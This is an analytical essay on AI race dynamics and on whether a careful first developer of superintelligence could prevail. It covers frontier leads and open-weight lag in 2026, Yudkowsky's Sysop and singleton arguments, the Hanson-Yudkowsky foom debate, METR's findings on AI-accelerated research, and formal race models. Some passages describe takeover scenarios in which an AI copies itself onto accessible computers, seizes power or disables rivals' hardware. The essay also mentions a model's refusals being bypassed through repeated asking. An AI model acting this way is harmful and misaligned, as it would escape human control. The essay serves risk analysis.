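His plan for humanity to choose its next step together, with a pause as one option, is also in tension with the end of his essay, where he said that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. Early experiments might frighten people enough to change their minds, but if they don't, they will have brought everyone closer to a superintelligence without giving anyone a way to stop.

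### Few leaders in 2026

AI has followed Goertzel's gradual path so far. Developers have sold and studied a long series of systems weaker than a superintelligence, including the assistants for scientists that he wanted. But only a handful of companies have the strongest systems, and they do not give them away.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

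Cost explains much of this. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre typically requires $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Even a company as large as Huawei can be far behind. Its AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the estimated computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

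But the leaders are close together. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks.

With so few companies at the frontier, each one's care matters. If five companies each have a 5% risk, the combined risk is 23%, and one of them could lower it to 19% by making itself perfectly safe. If all five cut their risk to 1%, the combined risk would be 5%. Five companies might manage this by agreeing on common standards, which would be much harder for a hundred.

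### How quickly others catch up

A few months after a capability first appears, many more people can use it, mostly because of open-weight models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change the model. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on its general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for more specific skills. Britain's AI Security Institute tested their ability to attack computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared them using data on the length of tasks AI can complete, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For each open model, the engineer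 Sebastian Raschka looked up how long before its release a closed model had first reached the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarized his results.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacking computer systems | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
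| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Attacking computer systems | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability at release | mostly 2 to 6 months |

The true lag of open models may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to the others.

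People who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. The files for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up has at least 64 specialized chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. But this barrier doesn't last long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

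Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The cost falls 75-fold per year when an ability is new and about 4.7-fold per year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, between 5-fold and 10-fold per year. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss to win customers.

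These figures are for running a model, and the cost of building one may fall at a different rate. Suppose the first superintelligence costs $100 billion to build. If the cost of building an equally capable one then fell threefold per year, a group with $10 million could afford one after a little over eight years. If the cost fell 13-fold per year, the group could afford one in less than four years.

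If a model's weights are public, people can use it without building their own. AISI warned that releasing weights is irreversible, because people can copy them to private computers where no one can monitor their use. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, since users with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Epoch AI reported that another open model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

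If a superintelligence's weights were released openly, everyone able to run and modify it would count as a developer. If 10,000 people did so and each had an independent 0.1% chance of removing whatever kept it safe, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 99.99%. The original developer's care would matter very little after the release.

### From a few builders to many

Only a few companies can afford to be the first to reach a new level of AI ability, but many developers can reach it later. Later developers can learn which methods worked, buy cheaper computing power, and train on the answers of stronger models, a technique called distillation. By the time thousands of people have that ability, the leaders have moved on to a new one, so the most advanced AI remains concentrated in a few companies even as older abilities spread.

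In the inevitability argument, n is therefore small at first and then grows. Suppose five leaders each build a superintelligence with a 1% risk, and later 100 followers each build one with a 5% risk. The leaders' combined risk is only 5%, but the total risk over the whole period is 99.4%. The leaders' care would have given the world some time. Its lasting value would depend on whether anyone used that time to protect people against the followers' machines, make safe methods cheap enough for everyone, or prevent the followers from building, for instance by controlling chips.

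The present lag is a poor guide to how much time there would be. Leaders can lengthen the lag by keeping their best systems to themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. Open developers may also stop publishing weights once their models become dangerous or valuable enough. And four months would matter more in a fast takeoff, because the leader could improve more in that time than the whole field had in the previous ten years.

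## The first-mover reply: how a small lead could settle the outcome

Twenty projects that each have a 5% chance of producing an unconstrained superintelligence have a 64% chance of producing at least one, but only if all twenty finish. Advocates of Friendly AI replied that the first superintelligence might stop later ones from being built. The risk would then depend on whether the first is safe, and with twenty equally placed projects it would be 5%.

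The first superintelligence can lower the total risk even if it is not certain to stop the others. Suppose that, if it is safe, it has probability s of stopping all 19 remaining projects and otherwise stops none. If none are stopped, the chance that at least one of the 19 goes wrong is about 62%, so the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − s) × 0.62.

| Chance that a safe first superintelligence stops the rest (s) | Total risk |
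|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 5% |

The first-mover reply is that the inevitability argument leaves out timing, since a safe superintelligence that arrives early enough might prevent anyone from building an unconstrained one.

But if the reply is right, a careful group has influence only in proportion to its chance of being first. If one of 20 equal projects made itself perfectly safe, the total risk would fall from 5% to 4.75%. A project with a 50% chance of winning could lower it to 2.5%. A careless winner would also be more dangerous, because no other group would have a machine that could resist the winner's.

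### The Sysop and the singleton

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the reply in *Creating Friendly AI*. He started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in separate communities called polises. The polises are at peace, but Yudkowsky doubted that this would last. He thought that either attack or defence might prove stronger at the limit of technology. If attackers could break through any defence, an aggressor would sooner or later appear. If defences were unbreakable, the ruler of a polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop it.

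Yudkowsky's solution was the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator who runs a computer network. A Friendly superintelligence would become the operating system of the whole Solar System. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but if somebody tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for example, the attempt would fail, just as an illegal operation fails on a computer. He imagined the AI developing nanotechnology by the fastest route, becoming the Sysop, and then offering every living person the choice to become software and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or to stay on Earth.

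The obvious objection is that nobody should have this much power. Yudkowsky answered that people abuse power because evolution gave them a tendency to do so, and that a designed mind need not have that tendency. He acknowledged that his case for letting the AI seek power as fast as possible depended entirely on this claim.

He also wanted a Friendly AI, rather than its programmers, to decide whether there would be a Sysop, by predicting the consequences. If it turned out that no single entity can be trusted with power, the AI would leave several independent civilizations in place. A safe first superintelligence might therefore refuse to stop the others, though if its predictions were good, it would refuse only when stopping them would be worse.

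As Bostrom described it in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), a singleton can prevent challenges to itself and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine, so it is not necessarily good. A singleton could end an arms race for ever, but it could also make a tyranny permanent, since no outside rival would be left to correct its mistakes. In these terms, the first-mover reply is that the first superintelligence would become a singleton or help somebody create one.

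Yudkowsky's chapter on policy describes a case in which the reply fails. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that slowly falls as computing power gets cheaper, and the best projects as peaks of different heights below it. Somebody builds an AI when the line touches the highest peak, so the project with the brightest researchers would win. He hoped they would also be the best at Friendliness. But he made an exception for a world with enough computing power to evolve an AI, where a project that skipped Friendliness would finish first. In that case, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

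If a project that cheats on safety always wins, the first superintelligence is safe only if nobody cheats, so the risk again grows with the number of projects. With a 1% chance of cheating per project, the chance that at least one cheats is about 10% for ten projects and 63% for a hundred. The first-mover reply therefore fails if skipping safety saves so much time that a careless project almost always wins.

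### How a lead grows

The faster AI improves, the more power a lead of a given length provides. Suppose a single number can describe an AI's ability, such as the amount of research it can do in a month, and a rival follows the same path L months behind the leader. If ability doubles every d months, the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as able as the rival. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as able if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as able if it doubles every month.

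Growth may also speed up. In Sotala's fast takeoff, the time needed to design a successor starts at two years and halves with each model, so speed would grow without limit as a certain date approached. Speed is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. If the leader has r months left and the rival has r + L, the leader is 1 + L/r times as fast. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.5 times as fast a year before its limit date and 7 times as fast a month before it.

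| Growth in ability | Six-month lead | Seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 4 | 1.5 |
| Doubles every month | 64 | 3 |
| Speeds up, 12 months before the limit | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Speeds up, 1 month before the limit | 7 | 2.6 |
| Speeds up, 1 week before the limit | 27 | 8 |

If growth accelerates, a barely noticeable lead can become very large near the end of the race. Under steady doubling, the leader's relative lead never grows, so a lead that is unimportant today will stay unimportant.

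Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Sotala's sequence assumes that every new model takes the same amount of work. If each model takes twice as much work as the last, an AI that is twice as fast will still need two years, so speed doubles every two years. If each takes three times as much, the intervals grow from two years to three and then to four and a half. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so the work probably gets harder, but nobody knows by how much.

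In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, Sotala gave an early example of software that improved itself. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO consisted of rules of thumb, some of which it used to create and modify others. Lenat gave it the rules of a science fiction wargame, and after many simulated battles it designed a fleet that won a tournament. The organizers changed the rules for the next contest and published them only shortly beforehand, but EURISKO won again because it had learned general principles that still applied. However, Lenat helped EURISKO improve, and it never became able to improve without him.

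### From a lead to control

Even a large ratio settles the outcome only if rivals can't copy what produced it. L shrinks if they steal the leader's programs or hire its researchers, and grows if the leader's AI speeds up only the leader's own research. For example, if two projects start with equal ability, and one doubles its ability every six months while the other takes a year, the first will be 32 times as able after five years.

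The leader must also be able to turn ability into power over its rivals. Sotala compared a superintelligence with early humans, who had no poison, sharp teeth or unusually good hearing. Nobody looking at their resources would have predicted that they would dominate the planet. An AI would start with more resources, since it could use whatever it could "hack, con or persuade" its way to and copy itself on to any computer it could access.

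The comparison supports the claim that intelligence can bring power, but humans took many thousands of years to dominate the planet, and no animal they faced could plan against them. A superintelligence would have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built. It would also need money and people's cooperation, at least at first. Doing research 64 times as fast as a rival would not give it 64 times as many soldiers, and the rival's government may have nuclear weapons. The leader would not have to conquer anyone, though, because disabling the computers on which a rival was training its machine might be enough.

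How much time the leader has depends partly on the balance between attack and defence, which Yudkowsky left open. If defence wins at the limit of technology, a rival's superintelligence may be impossible to remove once established. The leader would then have to act before the rival finished building it, which gives the leader at most L months.

Finally, the leader has to use its power. A company might refuse to sabotage a foreign laboratory because this would be illegal or could start a war, and a machine that respected its builder's wishes would then do nothing. These concerns would not stop an unconstrained superintelligence. A safe leader is therefore less likely than an unsafe one to stop its rivals, so the values of s near 100% in the first table look optimistic. Any delay by a safe leader also gives its rivals time to catch up.

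### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a long online debate about whether one project could pull far enough ahead to settle the outcome. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected a takeoff to involve many competitors who copied each other and traded with each other, as in earlier economic revolutions.

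Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve each other. Tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that such cycles are real and contribute to economic growth. But they usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

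Hanson's best historical case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the basis of the web. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone else. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a few important ideas were not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

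Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain, which did let one species take over the world. He attributed the difference partly to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. The computer mouse made Engelbart's engineers faster at some tasks but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that finds a better design for AIs can improve itself.

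Hanson accepted that some very old innovations had left only one winner. Our form of life, for instance, seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. But success was much less unequal when farming and industry arrived, mainly, he thought, because information had become "much leakier". The first farmers' neighbours could watch them and plant seeds of their own, whereas a chimpanzee cannot copy a human brain. Hanson also did not see why winning once should help AIs win again more than it helps teams of people with tools. Yudkowsky thought even farming was too small an advance to compare with an invention like AI.

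These cases are too few to decide the matter, and neither closely resembles an AI company. Evolution had no engineers who could study a competitor's brain and build a better one, and Engelbart's tools could not do research by themselves. An AI is easier to copy than a brain, though a company could hide it more easily than a farmer could hide a field of wheat.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what would make a lead large or small. Hanson listed factors that increase the differences between competitors, such as unequal resources and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, and factors that reduce them, such as shared standards and suppliers who profit when their customers win. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added others. For example, an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs from using them. He also expected projects with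 different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with his fellow scientists, especially if each saw itself as racing to reach "the Holy Grail".

One of Hanson's factors is the number of competitors. The more there are, the smaller the leader's margin over the runner-up tends to be. If the projects' finishing dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, the winner will be ahead by about 8 months on average with 5 projects, 5.5 months with 20, and 4 months with 100. A crowded field therefore weakens the first-mover reply by shortening the lead, and also by making it more likely that somebody is careless.

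### Leads and matching in 2026

The gaps between the leading developers are now small. If ability doubled every year, a typical seven-week lead on Epoch AI's index would make the leader only 1.1 times as able as its closest rival. For the same lead to make it 64 times as able, ability would have to double about every eight days, or 45 times as fast. Leads of this size would therefore decide the outcome only in a takeoff far faster than any progress yet observed.

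Rivals have matched even an unusually large jump. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic made as much progress in the two months before its model Claude Mythos Preview as would normally take half a year or more. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, such jumps are to be expected. Anthropic said that earlier AI models had not significantly helped with the advances behind the jump, and it kept the details secret because they would be useful to other researchers.

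The secrecy did not preserve much of a lead. *How good is Mythos?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied with Mythos Preview on every test of hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute gave to both. On a separate Microsoft test, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted. This evidence covers only one kind of ability and does not show that OpenAI copied anything. Both companies were already developing a new generation of larger models. But if competitors discover the same things independently, keeping them secret does little to extend a lead.

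These comparisons mostly cover released models, and a leader's best model may still be private. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an estimate that took unreleased models into account, after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

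On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic's progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

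The index may exaggerate the change, because it consists of tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't verify much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

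The unreleased models considerably change the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Public rankings could therefore show a close race while one company's unreleased models were increasing its lead.

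There is no good evidence that Anthropic is doing so. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and the other companies may have unreleased models too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the difference besides Anthropic outpacing the field. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

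### UberTool for sale

METR's finding supports Yudkowsky on one important point. Engelbart's tools never made his team much faster at building tools, whereas AI now seems to make AI research substantially faster. If every developer gets the same benefit, however, the main effect is a faster race. With a seven-week lead, halving the doubling time from a year to six months would raise the ratio between the leader and its rival only from 1.1 to 1.2.

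Anthropic hides the same kind of information as UberTool. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the removal of evidence from METR's report. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster, and he also called the information commercially sensitive. A company would have little reason to hide such things unless it believed competitors could use them, so the removal is evidence both that information could leak and that leaders are trying to stop it.

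But UberTool would not have sold its best tools, whereas Anthropic sells most of its models to anyone who will pay, including its competitors. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up research much less at Google DeepMind than at the leaders, because Google's own models are worse at coding, but adds that Google's researchers may be using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power. If so, they share in Anthropic's gains, and Anthropic needs Google's computers. Hanson expected this kind of mutual dependence to keep any one competitor from getting too far ahead.

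Revenue could still give the leader a growing advantage, since it pays for the computing power that produces the next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold per year and Anthropic's tenfold. If both rates continued, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's every year. But OpenAI had the larger business and the best model in 2023, and a smaller company still caught up. Todd also noted that fierce competition from open models keeps prices down, so customers throughout the economy get much of the benefit.

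The debate now depends largely on the parts of AI research that people still do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Such gaps limit the total speed-up. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but suppose AI does speed up the tasks it helps with 12-fold. If Anthropic as a whole were only twice as fast, AI would be helping with about 55% of the work. Even if AI made those tasks instantaneous, Anthropic would be only about 2.2 times as fast overall.

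But if AI learned to do 95% of the work instead of 55%, the leader would work nearly eight times as fast as without AI. During a seven-week lead, it would do work that would take about a year without AI, while a rival still at 55% would do 14 weeks' worth. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

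## Could a careful group be first?

If the first superintelligence could stop all the others, careful developers would need to succeed only once, but they would have to do it before anyone else. Advocates of Friendly AI therefore had to explain how a group that does extra work could beat rivals that skip it.

### One project, most people or everyone

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky gave his reasons for betting on a single project. He sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if one person or small group refuses to go along. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters or the United Nations, to act a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done.

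He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes work, but take decades and need some luck and a public already willing to listen. He considered local strategies usually the most plausible, because raising $100 million is much easier than bringing about global political change.

That only compares effort. Whether a local strategy can work at all depends on what the technology allows, and Yudkowsky described four possibilities.

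| What harmful AIs can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Who has to build carefully |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few harmful ones | Most developers |
| The first AI can't cause a global catastrophe | A single one, with the help of human institutions, can fend off any number of harmful ones | One developer, who need not be first |
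| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past the threshold can prevent harmful ones or protect people from them | The first developer |
| A single one can destroy humanity even if Friendly AIs try to stop it | None can stop people from building one AI after another | Every developer |

The last row matches the inevitability argument, and Yudkowsky agreed that humanity would be doomed in that world. He considered it unlikely, though he gave no detailed reason. He also stressed that people can't choose which row is true, any more than they can choose the speed of light.

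Yudkowsky planned for the case where the first AI must be Friendly because he thought sudden jumps in AI's intelligence were likely. He also chose this plan because it would still help if AI turned out to improve slowly. People could then switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the earlier technical work would still be useful.

This argument is good on how to design the machine but weaker on how to use the time before it exists. By his own account, a political movement takes decades to build. If people work only on winning and then find that they needed most developers to cooperate, they will have lost the decades they could have used to build that movement.

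Local strategies also cost far more now. In one quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly 100 times as much on computing and infrastructure as the sum in Yudkowsky's example. A group that needs this much money also needs investors and customers, who may not share its caution. Yudkowsky now supports a worldwide ban.

### Two problems instead of one

The main objection to the local strategy is that a careful group has to work out both how to build a superintelligence and how to make it Friendly. A careless group only has to work out how to build one, so it should finish first if the two groups are equally able.

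The anonymous forum post *My true rejection* argued that an AI that pursues something simple, such as IBM's share price, must be far easier to build than one that works out what all of humanity wants. It predicted that some team would therefore be able to deploy the simple kind "long before" a Friendly AI existed, and gave this as a reason not to donate to the Singularity Institute. Even a finished theory of Friendliness would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to put it into the machine. The post compared this with web browsers. Everyone knew the agreed technical standards, but for years commercial pressure led companies to release browsers that ignored those standards.

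One participant in the discussion replied that an AI told to maximize IBM's share price might hack the stock exchange or change how its own computers record the price, and probably wouldn't invent good products. Building an AI that raised the price in a way IBM's chief executive would approve of would take nearly all the work of building a Friendly one. This removes much of the selfish motive for skipping that work, but only for people who understand the danger. A team that doesn't understand it will still finish sooner by skipping the work, and will learn too late that it has built the wrong thing.

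To calculate how much a delay matters, suppose again that the finishing dates of equally able projects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, and that one careful project needs some extra time.

| Extra time for safety | Chance of beating one careless rival | Chance of beating four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| 6 months | 36% | 10% |
| 12 months | 24% | 5% |
| 24 months | 8% | 0.6% |

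Each month of head start makes up for one month of delay caused by safety work. If safety took two extra years, as Yudkowsky thought it might, the careful group would have to start two years ahead to be level with its rivals. Typical leads today are about seven weeks.

The careful group also has to decide how careful to be. Its chance of producing a good outcome is the chance that it wins multiplied by the chance that its machine is safe. Suppose one method is 95% reliable but takes 24 extra months, while a cruder one is 40% reliable and takes 6. Against four careless rivals, the reliable method has about a 0.6% chance of a good outcome and the crude one about 4%. On these invented figures, a group that cared only about a good outcome should choose the crude method. Competition can therefore lower safety standards even among people who don't care about winning for its own sake.

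### Talent, understanding and persuasion

One reply is that a careful group might be fast enough to win anyway. If safety adds 50% to the work, a group that works more than 1.5 times as fast as its rivals will still finish first. Anthropic, which emphasizes safety more than most of its rivals, had the top model on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so a company that does this can lead. But safety uses only a small part of Anthropic's research computing, so its success does not show that a company could lead if safety added 50% to its work.

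Yudkowsky put more weight on understanding. He had long thought that cheaper computing power would let less able people build an AI, and in his 2008 chapter he added that it does not help make the AI Friendly. So while computers are slow, only people with a deep understanding of intelligence can build an AI, and they are also the most likely to be able to make it safe. He did not expect "the good guys" to need supercomputers.

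AI developed through enormous computing power rather than deep understanding. Yudkowsky described something close to this as his "nightmare scenario", in which the mature, powerful and public techniques are ones that nobody can use to build a Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. He gave neural networks as an example of a technique that is too opaque. He may have been wrong that such systems can't be made safe. But a group that agreed with him and started again with a more transparent design would now be decades behind, and a group that uses the same networks as everyone else gets no head start from its deeper understanding.

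The remaining reply is that rivals might stop being careless once they understood that an unconstrained superintelligence would kill them too. A participant in the discussion of *My true rejection* could not imagine a programmer who understood Friendliness deliberately leaving it out. The post's author was less confident, having once worked for a company whose medical software, according to an epidemiological study, raised child mortality. The programmers there scoffed at the idea that their work could do harm.

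The conduct of the leading AI companies is better evidence than this anecdote. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) uses it as an epigraph. All three companies have kept building AI. However, the statement says only that the risk is worth reducing, and someone who puts it at 5% can sign and keep building. The reply works only if competitors believe that disaster is very likely unless they adopt much better methods.

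*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. For example, a rival could accept every warning about the danger and still think six weeks of testing is enough.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe is the winning team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

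Suppose the weaker of two teams takes no safety precautions. If the leader's capability is 0.2 higher, it must keep its safety level below 0.2 to win. The risk of disaster is at least 80% if the leader wins and 100% if it loses. With a lead of 0.9, the leader can win with a safety level of almost 0.9, which leaves a risk of about 10%.

The weaker team may not want to go that far. Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

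If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning would be worth about s − Δ to the weaker team, and letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The weaker team prefers to let the leader win if s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 80% at an enmity of 1, 60% at 0.5, and zero at 0.2 or below.

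This gives some support to the hope that persuading rivals of the danger would help. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with how bad a disaster is. Suppose a government values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a disaster at −100. Its enmity is 100/200, or 0.5. If it comes to believe a disaster would be far worse, say −900, its enmity falls to 100/1,000, or 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety.

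In these examples the teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where no team knows even that. With no information, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When a team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

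The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams (n) | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher μ, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, at μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

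"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In its model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer safety precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

All teams in the model have the same preferences, so none is more careful by nature, and the winner's safety level depends on the pressure from its rivals. A group that insisted on complete safety against rivals that took no precautions would need a lead of more than 1 to win. At μ = 4, its chance of winning would be 28% against one such rival, instead of 50%, and 5% against four, instead of 20%. At μ = 1, it could never win with complete safety, and the best it could do for the world against one reckless rival would be to lower its safety to one third, which would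 give a 7% chance of a good outcome.

### What later models changed

Some of these results depend on the model's simplicity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing capabilities makes countries compete less if they discover they are far apart and more if they discover they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead adds more to the chance of victory. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so the model may overstate the danger of a race in which luck plays a large part.

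The teams in that model also make one decision and never revise it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own constant speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

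If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader goes only a limited distance beyond what safety research can handle before pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are possible. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, safety research advances half as fast as the firms do, and the risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. Both firms are then better off if they both keep pace with safety research than if they both race, once the risk exceeds 10% a year. The firms in this example count only their own profits, and they would hold back at a lower risk if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

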